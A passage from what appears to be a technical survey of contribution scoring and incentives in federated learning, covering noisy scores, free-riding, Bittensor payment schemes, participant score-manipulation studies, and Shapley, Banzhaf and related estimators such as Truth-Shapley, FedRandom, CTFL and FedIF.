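With $V = 100$ and the same numbers as before, the best price falls from $100 to $69 and quality from 10 to 6.9. If the score also reflects only half of each improvement, quality falls to 3.6. Unbiased noise can therefore reduce effort, because the server's best response to poor measurements is to offer weaker incentives.

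Compressed scores can also drive out participants with good data. In the $100 example, suppose clean labels cost $10 to produce and random labels cost nothing. After costs, the participant with clean labels keeps $11.50 and the one with random labels keeps $17.30. If both could make $12 elsewhere, only the participant with clean labels would leave.

How easily participants can leave depends on the federation. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes projects whose members agreed beforehand to take part from open ones that attract volunteers with incentives. A participant with an unfairly low score may be unable to leave the first kind of project, but it can still stop spending on its data.

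### Effort under rank prizes

Rank prizes change the result for risk-neutral participants. Take two participants with equal costs, where the higher scorer receives $D$ more than the other. In the tournament model of Lazear and Rosen, effort depends on how much a small improvement raises the chance of winning. If the two scores have independent, normally distributed errors, each participant chooses

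$$q^* = \frac{Db}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma c}$$

Here noise reduces effort directly, because it makes the winner depend more on luck. With $c = 10$, $b = 1$ and errors of 3 points, a prize gap of about $1,060 produces a quality of 10. If the errors double, quality halves unless the server also doubles the gap. (The formula stops working when the noise is very small, because the effort it predicts would cost more than the prize is worth.)

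Under rank prizes, incentives depend on the ratio $b/\sigma$, so a score's weak response does no harm if the noise is equally small. For example, the cosine-based score under FedAvg had a small gap between clean and random labels, but the gap hardly varied between runs, so the clean participant would almost always win. Proportional pay would barely reward its clean labels. GTG-Shapley would motivate participants poorly under either rule, because its gap was small and its noise was large.

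### Free-riding and reimbursement

Even with perfect scores, participants have a reason to let others supply the training data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) models participants that each want the shared model's error on their own kind of data to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$ with high probability. Participant $i$ gains 1 if it meets this target and loses $c_i$ for each training example it supplies. The paper allows participants' data to differ, so a participant may gain more from examples like its own. In a test with handwritten characters from two sources, the error on one source fell as its share of a fixed-size training set grew.

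Their simplest example has two participants, Alice and Bob, and two kinds of case. Alice mostly sees the first kind and Bob mostly the second, but both need a model that handles both. Suppose each sees the other's kind 2 per cent of the time, and each needs 95 per cent confidence that the model's error is at most 1 per cent. If each supplies one example, there is about a 96 per cent chance that they have both kinds, which is enough. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs 149 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing Bob's kind. This lopsided outcome is stable, because Alice would miss the target with fewer examples and Bob already meets it without supplying any.

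Here the outcome that takes less effort is also stable, so Alice and Bob could settle on it instead. In other cases that Procaccia and colleagues construct, even the best stable outcome takes far more effort than cooperation, and the ratio between the two has no upper limit as the error target becomes stricter.

Their remedy is to let a planner decide how much each participant contributes. Participants first describe the distribution of their data. The planner calculates an allocation, participants supply their assigned numbers of examples $m_i$, and each receives

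$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

where $C_i$ is a constant. The allocation ensures that everyone who reports honestly meets the target, so an honest participant ends up with

$$1 - c_i m_i + (c_i m_i + C_i) = 1 + C_i$$

Because the payment exactly cancels the cost, a participant gains nothing by misrepresenting its data to get a smaller assignment, and may lose the accuracy it wanted. Procaccia and colleagues call this rule "pay what you contribute". Finding the lowest-cost allocation is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximation. For a finite set of candidate models, its cost exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor.

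They also prove a limited uniqueness result for two participants, where a participant's own report affects their payment only by changing the allocation. Under a technical condition that their approximation meets for large enough contributions, such a payment can make honest reporting the best strategy only if it reimburses each participant's exact cost, plus or minus a constant.

The theorem avoids the measurement problem by assuming that the planner knows what each example costs, can make participants supply the assigned number and can count on the labels being correct. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that checking contributions without access to the raw data is hard, and suggest cryptographic proofs and auditable records. Such tools might show that a hospital trained on 1,000 scans, but they would not by themselves show that the scans were labeled with the right diagnoses.

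A small extension shows what happens if the measurement is off. If the server counts only a share $h$ of each contribution, an honest participant ends up with

$$1 + C_i - (1-h)\,c_i m_i$$

At $h = 0.9$, a participant fails to recover 10 per cent of its costs and would prefer a smaller assignment, so it has a reason to misdescribe its data. At $h = 1.1$, it profits on every example and would prefer a larger assignment. As in the effort model, errors that average zero do no damage if participants are risk-neutral, but a consistent error still distorts their incentives.

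The rule also needs money from outside the federation. The planner can recover some of it by charging an entry fee (a negative $C_i$), but participants will refuse a fee higher than what it would cost them to reach the target alone. The rule is not Shapley fair, because it reimburses costs without paying extra for data that help the model more.

### Rivals in the same federation

In the drug-discovery consortium MELLODDY, pharmaceutical companies trained models together but had reasons to hold back because they were competitors. Pejo and colleagues call this arrangement "co-opetition" and argue that it needs fair and reliable contribution scores to succeed. They give no evidence on how the companies responded to scores.

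Rivalry adds a cost to the effort model, because better data also strengthen the competition. If each point of quality costs a company $h$ in lost advantage, it chooses

$$q^* = \frac{wb - h}{c}$$

With $w = 100$, $c = 10$ and $h = 30$, an accurate score leads to a quality of 7, while a score that reflects half of each improvement leads to a quality of 2. Without rivalry, the same error cuts quality from 10 to 5, so a score that responds too weakly does proportionally more damage among competitors. Competitors may also gain from lowering each other's scores, especially when they share a fixed pot.

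### Systems that already pay by score

The clearest live examples are on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a payment system they used there to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could take part without approval. A validator, which plays the server's role, tests how much a participant's update $u_i$ improves the current model $M$:

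$$L(M) - L(M + \beta u_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a random sample of training text, and $\beta$ scales the update down to make the test less noisy. The validator tests each update on its own, so two participants whose updates overlap each get full credit. To discourage copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text and checks whether the update helps more on that text than on other text.

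The raw scores turned out to be unstable. The same participant using the same strategy could get very different scores in consecutive rounds, and the validator had time to compare only five participants per round. Rankings within a round were more consistent, so Gauntlet turns them into a running rating, much as chess players have ratings. It combines the rating with the copying check into a score $s_i$ and pays each participant a share of

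$$\frac{(s_i - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_j (s_j - s_{\min})^2}$$

Basing rewards on the square of each score's distance above the lowest score encourages participants to pool their computers instead of registering many weak ones. Squaring also magnifies scoring errors. If an error puts one of two equal participants 20 per cent further above the lowest score than the other, that participant earns 44 per cent more.

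Some evidence suggests that participants responded to the payments. The supplied software processed about 400,000 tokens (pieces of text) per participant in each round, but participants could change it. In the first half of training, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one with 15 participants each processing that amount. Lidin and colleagues infer that participants processed more text or tuned their settings, but they could not measure how much text anyone used and had no comparison run with a different payment rule. By the end, the two models performed about equally well on three standard tests.

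*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run on the same system, in which at least 70 participants helped train a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end graphics processors. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them. Participants could come and go freely, and newcomers usually replaced those who left, but participation was still lower than planned, so the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule. The published figures don't show why participants left or how many of the rejected updates were good.

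Both runs used public text, so the payments rewarded computing power and technical skill. The runs are weak evidence of whether a hospital would clean its private records for a better score.

Evidence from the wider network suggests that pay can be only weakly related to performance. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed all 64 of the network's active subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Each subnet is a marketplace for a different service, such as translation or data storage, and most of the 121,567 accounts belonged to "miners", who do the work. Miners' pay correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.30 with their performance scores, but at 0.50 to 0.80 with their stake, the tokens they had locked up in the network. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality.

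That conclusion needs some caution. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their performance measure is a score from the network's validators, so it may be wrong too. Successful miners may also have large stakes because they saved past earnings. And some subnets gave most of the reward to the best performer, which would weaken the correlation between performance and pay even if the scores were perfect. One was the model-training subnet that Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. They have since replaced its winner-takes-all rule with continuous payments in proportion to each participant's work.

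Covenant AI, the company behind Gauntlet, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. This is the best-documented departure from the network, and it had nothing to do with inaccurate scores. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company objected to how much control a co-founder had over the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that the co-founder disputed parts of this account.

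Researchers know very little about how real participants respond to wrong scores. Studies of live systems record payments and participation, but don't compare participants' scores with their true contributions and then follow who left, cut spending or cheated. Predictions about leaving and data quality come from models that assume participants calculate their profits exactly. Real organisations may react more strongly to a score that seems unfair, or may not react at all if the reward is small compared with the value of the model.

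### Manipulating scores

Participants can sometimes manipulate rewards without any technical skill. In *OursFed* by Xin, Lu and colleagues, participants report how evenly their models treat different social groups, and the server uses the reports to set rewards. Xin and colleagues show that under a simple reward rule, participants do best by claiming to belong to the fairest category, whether or not they do. They propose a menu of contracts with different rewards and data requirements, designed so that each participant prefers the contract for its true category. However, the calculation multiplies each reward by the participant's actual fairness, so the server would still need a way to verify that fairness.

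Scores that the server measures itself are also open to manipulation. Pejo and colleagues used census records to test whether one of five participants could raise its own score by sending a specially designed update. They compared its scores with those of an honest participant in the same rounds. In the individual rounds tested, the GTG-Shapley score rose by 76 to 160 per cent when participants had similar data and by 54 to 68 per cent when they had dissimilar data. Leave-one-out scores rose by a larger percentage, partly because they started close to zero. In absolute terms, the GTG-Shapley score rose by no more than 0.005 with similar data.

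The attacker knew the scoring method, held the server's entire test set and saw the other participants' updates before sending its own. Pejo and colleagues call this a hypothetical worst case. It could arise if a participant also ran the server or colluded with the network provider.

The manipulated updates often improved the shared model, since updates that reduce the model's loss get higher scores. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether this counts as an attack, and suggest that the participant may deserve its higher score. ACE, the earlier attack on cosine-based scores, had a similar side effect. But an attacker that holds the test set can fit its update to that set, so part of the measured improvement may disappear on new data. The other participants may also object to sharing the reward with someone who did not earn it with data.

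In a second test, the attacker tried to lower a rival's score while limiting the damage to the model. It needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the test set, though it still saw the other participants' updates. The attack worked best when participants had different data, because a rival with distinctive data is easier to single out. With similar census data, the effect was mostly too small to detect. In every case the attacker's own score fell by more than its rival's, so the attack would make sense only for a participant that cared more about harming a competitor than about its own reward. Repeated attacks also made the model worse, which a server could notice by tracking its performance.

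*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a threat that requires much less access. A server that computes exact scores by retraining can't access the raw data, so it has to rely on participants to use the right data in each run. A participant that knows the scoring formula can misrepresent its data in these runs without seeing the test set or anyone else's updates.

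Their experiments had three participants whose data were divided into 11 or 12 blocks. In each of 90 runs, one randomly chosen participant cheated. Across the three settings, participants held different records, different features of the same records, or a mixture of both.

| Score | Different records | Different features | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +139% | +106% | +210% |
| Banzhaf value | +348% | +81% | +262% |
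| Beta Shapley | +16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Beta Shapley is a semivalue that gives extra weight to some coalition sizes, and Truth-Shapley is Zheng and colleagues' own method. Leave-one-out scores rose more than fiftyfold in all three settings, again from values close to zero. Under the Shapley value, the cheat's gain came entirely from the honest participants' scores. Judging by the average figures, the cheat's share of the credit in the first setting rose from about a third to four-fifths. If the server had used the false scores to choose the two best blocks of data, the model's accuracy would have dropped from 89.9 to 83.5 per cent.

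### Making honesty the best policy

In Truth-Shapley, the server first calculates a Shapley value for each participant, using only coalitions in which every participant contributes either all of its data or none. It then divides each participant's value among that participant's data blocks with a second Shapley calculation, which can move credit between the blocks but can't change the participant's total.

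To see why this helps, write a participant's score as a weighted sum of the utilities of all coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

A participant has no reason to misrepresent part of its data if coalitions containing only that part have zero weight in its own score and in the others' total. For smaller coalitions that contain all of its data, the weight should be zero or positive in its own score and zero or negative in the others' total, so that the participant wants each of those coalitions to perform as well as possible. Zheng and colleagues prove that, given one assumption about what participants believe, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for honesty to be a participant's best strategy. They also prove that Truth-Shapley is the only method that satisfies efficiency, additivity, and versions of the null-player and symmetry axioms at both levels.

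The ordinary Shapley value already meets these conditions when each participant counts as a single unit, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. It can fail to meet them when the server values blocks separately and adds up the values. Truth-Shapley also needs fewer retraining runs in that case. With three participants and four blocks each, it uses 176 coalitions (including the empty one), compared with 4,096 for the ordinary Shapley value.

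Truth-Shapley depends on each participant believing that its real dataset would produce the best model it can achieve. This is reasonable for a hospital that has already used all its best data to train the shared model. It fails if the hospital held back good records to protect a competitive advantage, because it could then use them only for scoring. It also fails if a participant has seen the test set and can invent data that fit it better than its real records do. Truth-Shapley therefore doesn't protect against the test-set access that Pejo and colleagues studied.

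The zeros in the table are also not a fully independent test, because the simulated cheater changed its data only where it had an incentive to under the scoring formula, and Truth-Shapley is designed to remove those incentives. A participant acting out of spite or mistaken beliefs could still distort the scores.

Honest reporting doesn't fix faulty test sets or noisy measurements either. The guarantee covers only how participants report the data they already have. Whether they spend money improving it still depends on how much the score changes with data quality.

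## Which scoring methods give steadier estimates?

A server can reduce the random error in its scores by using a less sensitive score, choosing more carefully which coalitions to test, or averaging over several training runs. How much this helps depends on how much of the error is random.

### The Banzhaf value

Because the Shapley value gives a few coalitions much more weight than the rest, one unlucky training run can shift a score noticeably. The *Banzhaf value* weights all coalitions equally:

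$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lionel Penrose devised the Banzhaf value in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 while studying voting power. In the earlier three-participant example, A adds 50 points alone, 10 to B, 80 to C and 10 to B and C together, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 37.5. B also gets 37.5, and C gets 32.5. The Shapley values were 35, 35 and 30.

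Wang and Jia, who proposed it as a remedy for unstable rankings, measure robustness by the *safety margin*, the smallest disturbance of the utilities that can reverse a ranking. The definition covers only pairs that differ clearly. Participant $i$ must beat participant $j$ by at least $\tau$ on average at every coalition size:

$$\operatorname*{average}_{|S| = k} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] \ge \tau \qquad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, n-2$$

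where $S$ excludes both participants. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in all $2^n$ utilities. Wang and Jia give these margins:

$$\text{leave-one-out: } \tau, \qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} \binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\,2^{n/2-1}$$

They prove that no other semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. By their own definition, all three figures are too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With leave-one-out, for example, moving two utilities by $\tau/2$ in opposite directions closes a gap of $\tau$, and that disturbance has a size of only $\tau/\sqrt{2}$. The ratios between the margins are still correct:

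| Participants | Shapley margin ÷ leave-one-out margin | Banzhaf margin ÷ leave-one-out margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 13 | 512 |

The gap between two scores is a weighted sum of utilities, and the Banzhaf value has the largest margin because it weights those utilities equally. A disturbance does the most damage when it is concentrated on the utilities with the largest weights, and with equal weights no utility is more vulnerable than the others. For the same reason, a simple average of equally noisy measurements is less noisy than any other weighted average.

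The advantage is smaller in practice than the last row suggests, because the total disturbance also grows with the number of coalitions. Suppose the server tests every coalition once and each utility has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. With ten participants, the gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.24 points under the Shapley value and 0.09 under the Banzhaf value. With five participants, the standard deviations are 0.58 and 0.50. With three, the two values always give the same gaps between scores.

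Banzhaf values can give much steadier rankings than Shapley values when a server scores many small items. In Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiment, Banzhaf rankings had an average correlation of 0.856 between runs, while Shapley rankings barely agreed.

### Reusing every test

The Banzhaf value also has a convenient estimator. The server tosses a coin for each participant to decide who joins a coalition, tests the resulting model and repeats this many times. The estimate is

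$$\hat\beta_i = \text{average utility of coalitions with } i \;-\; \text{average utility of coalitions without } i$$

Every test counts towards every participant's score. To keep the largest error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the server needs a number of tests that grows as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

Sampling marginal contributions separately for each participant requires about $n$ times as many by Wang and Jia's bounds.

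Reuse isn't always better in a small group. The next table gives approximate standard errors for the three-participant example if the server can run 100 tests. Separate sampling uses two tests for each marginal contribution.

| | Reusing every test | Separate sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5.8 points | 7.2 points |
| C | 6.1 points | 3.2 points |

C's marginal contributions vary little (10, 40, 40 and 40), so separate sampling measures them well. The reuse method, however, compares coalitions whose utilities differ widely because of A and B. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the variance of a sample-reuse estimator depends on the size of the utilities, while the variance of separate sampling depends on the differences in utility between neighbouring coalitions. To address this, the paper fits a function that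 predicts the utilities and uses sampling to correct its errors, so the variance depends on how well the function fits.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) likewise estimates Banzhaf values by regression. It far outperformed sampling methods on all eight datasets tested, but the tests scored a model's input features rather than participants.

### Objections to Banzhaf scores

The safety margin is based on the worst possible noise, which Wang and Jia concede may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. The theorem also covers only pairs in which one participant beats the other at every coalition size. In the three-participant example, A scores 40 points more than C when each trains alone, but C adds 30 points more than A when joining B, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their ranking. Participants with complementary data are likely to form such pairs.

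Real noise also has structure. In 2023, Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, studied a wider family of scores in which each other participant joins the coalition with probability $w$:

$$\beta_i^{(w)} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w^{|S|}(1-w)^{n-1-|S|}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weighted Banzhaf value equals the ordinary Banzhaf value at $w = 0.5$, the leave-one-out score at $w = 1$, and what a participant achieves alone at $w = 0$. The same coin-tossing estimator works for any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 if the coin lands on "join" with probability $w$.

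In their noise model, each absent participant multiplies the variance of a coalition's utility by $a$, and each member multiplies it by $b$. A third number, $c$, describes how closely the errors of coalitions with and without a given participant are related. If $c$ is smaller than both $a$ and $b$, the steadiest semivalue has

$$w^* = \frac{a-c}{a+b-2c}$$

When $a = b$, the best $w$ is 0.5, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If large coalitions are less noisy, the best $w$ is higher and gives them more weight. For example, it is 0.75 when $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$.

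Li and Yu tested the scores on 20 datasets, valuing 1,000 or 2,000 individual records in each. They computed every ranking ten times with different random seeds. The ordinary Banzhaf value, which has $w = 0.5$, was steadier than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, but another $w$ was steadier than both on 19. They picked the best $w$ from 21 candidates after seeing the results, whereas a server would have to choose $w$ without them. They tested the formula for $w^*$ on real training noise only in small problems with ten records. On two of these datasets it gave about 0.53, so the ordinary Banzhaf value was close to the recommended one.

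The steadiest score was often not the most useful. On the 2dplanes dataset, Banzhaf rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs, compared with 0.26 for Shapley rankings. But when Li and Yu used the scores to find wrong labels, the Banzhaf value had an F1 score of 0.35 and the Shapley value 0.41. In Wang and Jia's own tests, the Banzhaf value was best at finding wrong labels on six of 13 datasets, but on the Wind dataset it reached only 0.36, against 0.57 for the Shapley value.

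The Banzhaf value usually gave the most stable rankings when Tamine and colleagues switched performance measures. On the Pol dataset, however, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.40 for the Banzhaf value and 0.67 for the Shapley value.

Banzhaf scores also don't add up to the total utility. In the three-participant example they sum to 107.5, although the full model is worth 100. A server with a fixed budget of $10,000 can rescale them to pay $3,488, $3,488 and $3,023, close to the Shapley payments of $3,500, $3,500 and $3,000. However, the scaling factor depends on the utility function, so rescaled scores are no longer additive. A federation that rewards both accuracy and attack resistance could not calculate the two sets of rescaled scores separately and then add them.

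### Testing the most uncertain participant next

A server that keeps the Shapley value can use its evaluations more efficiently. Ordinary sampling gives every participant the same number of evaluations, even when some scores are already much more certain than others. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced greedy active estimation, which always gives the next evaluation to the participant with the lowest fidelity score, the signal-to-noise ratio described earlier. They prove that, for a given sampling method, this makes the lowest fidelity score in the group as high as the evaluation budget allows.

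Suppose the server in the three-participant example can compute at most 300 marginal contributions. An equal split would give each participant 100, and the lowest fidelity score would be 169. The greedy method would give A and B about 126 each and C only 47, because C's marginal contributions vary less. All three fidelity scores would then be about 213.

The second part of the method chooses which coalition sizes to sample. Large marginal contributions affect an average most, so the server samples each size $k$ with a probability proportional to

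$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{marginal contribution})^2 \mid \text{size } k\bigr]}$$

It then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. For A, these square roots are 50 for joining first, 57 for joining second and 10 for joining last, so the server would have A join last in about 9 per cent of samples instead of a third.

The server has to estimate these probabilities from a pilot sample, and the estimates can be poor. In a test with ten holders of credit-card data, ordinary sampling had a mean squared error of 0.0027. Using only the estimated probabilities raised it to 0.0215, while blending them with equal probabilities lowered it to 0.0007. In another test, with ten holders of hotel reviews, the error fell from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. A version that sampled all coalition sizes almost equally did just as well there, so the gain probably came from choosing the participants rather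 than the sizes.

Each method in these experiments had a budget of about 1,300 marginal contributions. Ten participants form only 1,024 coalitions, so the server could have computed exact Shapley values with fewer evaluations. Greedy estimation is therefore more useful in larger groups. It reduces only sampling error, so each measured utility still includes random variation from its training run.

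### Owen sampling

The Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over every $w$ from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \beta_i^{(w)}\,dw$$

For A in the three-participant example, $\beta^{(w)} = 50 - 10w - 30w^2$, and the integral is 35, as before. Owen sampling estimates the integral by choosing a few values of $w$ and sampling coalitions at each.

KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, apply this idea in a method called FedOwen. It uses $Q$ evenly spaced values, $1/Q, 2/Q, \dots, 1$. They prove that the estimate converges to the Shapley value as $Q$ and the number of samples grow. Their experiments, however, used $Q = 2$, so $w$ was only ever 0.5 or 1. Small coalitions then count for too little, even with unlimited samples:

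| | Shapley value | $w$ = 0.5 and 1 | $w$ = 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 23.8 | 35.6 |
| B | 35 | 23.8 | 35.6 |
| C | 30 | 36.3 | 30.6 |

Using FedOwen's two values of $w$ moves C from last place to first. Using the midpoint of each half of the range instead, as in the last column, nearly removes the error without extra computation.

KhademSohi and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm doesn't match the integral either. It credits only the participants drawn into a coalition, as they join one at a time. With $Q = 2$, it would give A, B and C average scores of 28.8, 28.8 and 20.6.

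FedOwen also stops adding participants in a given order once the remaining possible gain is small. KhademSohi and colleagues argue that this leaves the estimate unbiased, but participants the server hasn't yet added get no credit for that order. If the server stops when a coalition has reached 96 of 100 points, a last participant who would have added 4 points gets zero.

The experiments had 100 participants with very uneven data, and ten of them trained in each round. The server used the scores to select participants and weight their updates. With the same number of tests for each method, FedOwen produced a more accurate final model than ordinary Shapley sampling in 28 of 30 settings, with a median gain of about half a percentage point. The Banzhaf value did worse than ordinary Shapley sampling in 27 of the 30. These results concern model accuracy, so they don't show whether FedOwen's scores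 are steadier or closer to the exact Shapley values.

### Averaging over training runs

The methods so far make better use of the tests from one training process, while FedRandom (Geimer et al., 2026) repeats the training. In each round, the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random (FedAvg, FedAvgM, FedAdagrad, FedAdam or FedYogi). FedRandom trains the model 30 times this way, computing Shapley values from recombined updates, and averages the scores.

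FedRandom runs give similar results because each uses a similar mix of rules. Across datasets, a participant's share of the credit varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, well below the 5 to 7 points between fixed rules on CIFAR-10.

Geimer and colleagues compared FedRandom with averaging the estimates from one run of each of eight rules. They tested 324 scenarios with different datasets, data splits, amounts of local training and random seeds, which took more than 12,000 training runs. FedRandom's estimates had lower variance in 94 per cent of scenarios. They were closer to the participants' shares of the data in 85 per cent, and their largest error for any one participant was smaller in 82 per cent.

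FedRandom's gains in accuracy were mostly modest. According to the paper's abstract, it cuts the distance from the size-based reference by more than a third in half of all scenarios. But the paper's table of average distances shows a cut that large in only three of 36 combinations of dataset, data split and local training, all on MNIST. The median reduction is about 11 per cent, and in three combinations the distance increased. Averages can hide larger gains in individual scenarios, but the table gives the abstract's claim little support.

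The comparison also favours FedRandom because its average covers 30 runs instead of eight, and the eight include Krum, which had by far the largest errors in the group's earlier study. Comparing 30 FedRandom runs with 30 ordinary FedAvg runs would show whether mixing the rules helps.

### Variance and bias

Averaging reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. If a score has bias $b$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between independent runs, the expected squared error of an average over $R$ runs is

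$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

Suppose a participant's share of the credit varies by 3 points between runs. If the bias is 1 point, averaging 30 runs lowers the typical error from 3.2 points to 1.1. If the bias is 5 points, the typical error falls only from 5.8 to 5.0.

FedRandom's results look more like the second case. On CIFAR-10 with nearly equal datasets and two local passes, a participant's share varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so the average of 30 runs should have a random error of only about 0.1 points. Yet its average worst error was 0.267, or about 27 points if the shares are fractions of 1. It isn't clear why this is so much larger than the 6 points Geimer and colleagues found for FedAvg in their earlier study, but even a 6-point error would be almost entirely systematic.

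When participants hold similar amounts of similar data, real differences in quality are unlikely to explain such an error. Possible causes include recombining updates and using an unrepresentative test set. Chance effects shared by all the runs, such as those from using the same starting weights, would also remain after the averaging.

Resampling data has the same limit. Jia and Pei describe a way to estimate how Shapley values vary when data sources supply random batches that needs less data. The market operator collects one pool of records from each source and repeatedly samples from it, instead of requesting new records for every calculation. More samples make the average score steadier, but it converges on the value of the pool. If a hospital's pool contains unusually many rare cases, the operator will keep overestimating what the hospital's future batches are worth.

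A small federation could therefore make better use of the computation FedRandom requires. With three participants, 30 training runs require 90 local training jobs, one per participant per run. Retraining a model for every coalition takes only 12, so the server could compute the fully retrained Shapley value seven times and average the results. This would reduce random error and avoid the bias from recombined updates, although errors in the test set would remain. With five participants, retraining every coalition once takes 80 jobs, compared with FedRandom's 150. FedRandom takes fewer jobs than retraining every coalition once only when there are six or more participants.

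## How can noisy data be scored, with or without a clean test set?

If a scoring method always gives random labels scores as high as clean ones, averaging over more runs won't correct the error. The server needs independent evidence of which updates are good. Depending on the federation, it may have trusted test data, individual updates, both or neither.

### Tracing correct predictions to training records

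One approach is to find the training records behind each correct prediction. *Fast, Robust and Interpretable Participant Contribution Estimation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as CTFL (contribution tracing for federated learning). The participants jointly train a model made of readable rules. In a model that predicts income, for example, "capital gains above $21,000" counts toward high income and "capital gains below $5,000" counts toward low income. Each rule has a weight, and the model predicts the class with the greater total weight.

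The server then scores the participants in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the test cases and keeps those the model classifies correctly.
2. For each of these cases, it lists the active rules that support the correct class.
3. It looks for training records with the same label that activate at least a share $\tau$ of those rules, measured by weight.
4. It divides one point per test case among the participants in proportion to their matching records.

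If $m_i(x)$ is the number of participant $i$'s records that match test case $x$, and there are $T$ test cases, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{x \text{ correct}} \frac{m_i(x)}{\sum_j m_j(x)}$$

In one example, one of four test cases is a person whom the model correctly classifies as having a low income, and this case activates two low-income rules with weights 1 and 0.5. Participant B has six low-income records that activate both rules, and C has two that activate only the rule with weight 1. C's records therefore cover 1/1.5 of the weight, or 67 per cent. With $\tau = 0.6$, they count as matches, so B earns ¼ × 6/8 = 3/16 and C earns 1/16. With $\tau = 1$, only B's records match, so B earns the full ¼.

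A mislabelled record gets no credit from test cases of its true class, because step 3 requires the same label. It can still match a test case of the class it was wrongly given, though a high $\tau$ makes this less likely. When the model misclassifies a test case, the server can also trace the mistake to suspect training records, which are those that have the wrongly predicted label and activate the same rules.

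Proportional credit rewards copying. If C submitted each of its two records three times, its credit would rise from 1/16 to 1/8. Another version of CTFL therefore splits each point equally among all participants with at least a minimum number of matches. This removes the reward for copying, but also for supplying more good data.

Wang and colleagues tested CTFL with eight participants on tabular data, such as census and bank records. They relabelled 10 to 50 per cent of two participants' records, either at random or with the opposite label. As the share of bad labels rose, these participants' scores fell steadily under the proportional version of CTFL but fluctuated under leave-one-out and sampled Shapley. The experiment shows that CTFL detects label noise. It doesn't show that a proportional fall in score, which Wang and colleagues regard as the right response, leads to the right payment,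 because the damage from a given share of wrong labels depends on the task.

They also removed the five highest-scoring participants one at a time and retrained the model. Accuracy should drop quickly if the scores identified the best data. CTFL did best on two datasets whose participants had different mixes of classes, and roughly matched the best alternative elsewhere.

CTFL requires participants to send the server a list of the rules that each training record activates, which can reveal facts about individuals. Participants also compile these lists themselves, so they could forge them. A record falsely listed as activating every rule would match every correctly classified test case with the same label. The server could reject lists with contradictory rules, but a more careful forgery would be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues argue that participants don't know the rules, but participants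 need the rules to compile the lists.

### Comparing updates with a trusted gradient

FedIF, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, also works for images. At the start of each round, the server calculates the gradient of the loss $L$ on trusted validation data. A small update $u_i$ changes this loss by about $\langle \nabla L, u_i \rangle$, so the participant's score for the round is

$$\Phi_i = -\frac{\langle u_i, \nabla L(M_{\text{old}}) \rangle}{\|u_i\|}$$

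The score is positive if the update points in a direction that reduces the loss. Dividing by the update's length stops a large, noisy update from dominating. When half the participants added strong noise to their updates, the final model reached 56 to 58 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in versions of FedIF with this step, and 37 to 40 per cent in versions without it.

The server rescales each round's scores to run from 0 to 1 and blends the result $\Psi_i$ into a running score:

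$$\Omega_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\Omega_i^{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\Psi_i$$

Suppose three participants score 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 in a round. Rescaling turns these scores into 1, 0.8 and 0. If all three had a running score of 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, their new running scores are 0.65, 0.59 and 0.35.

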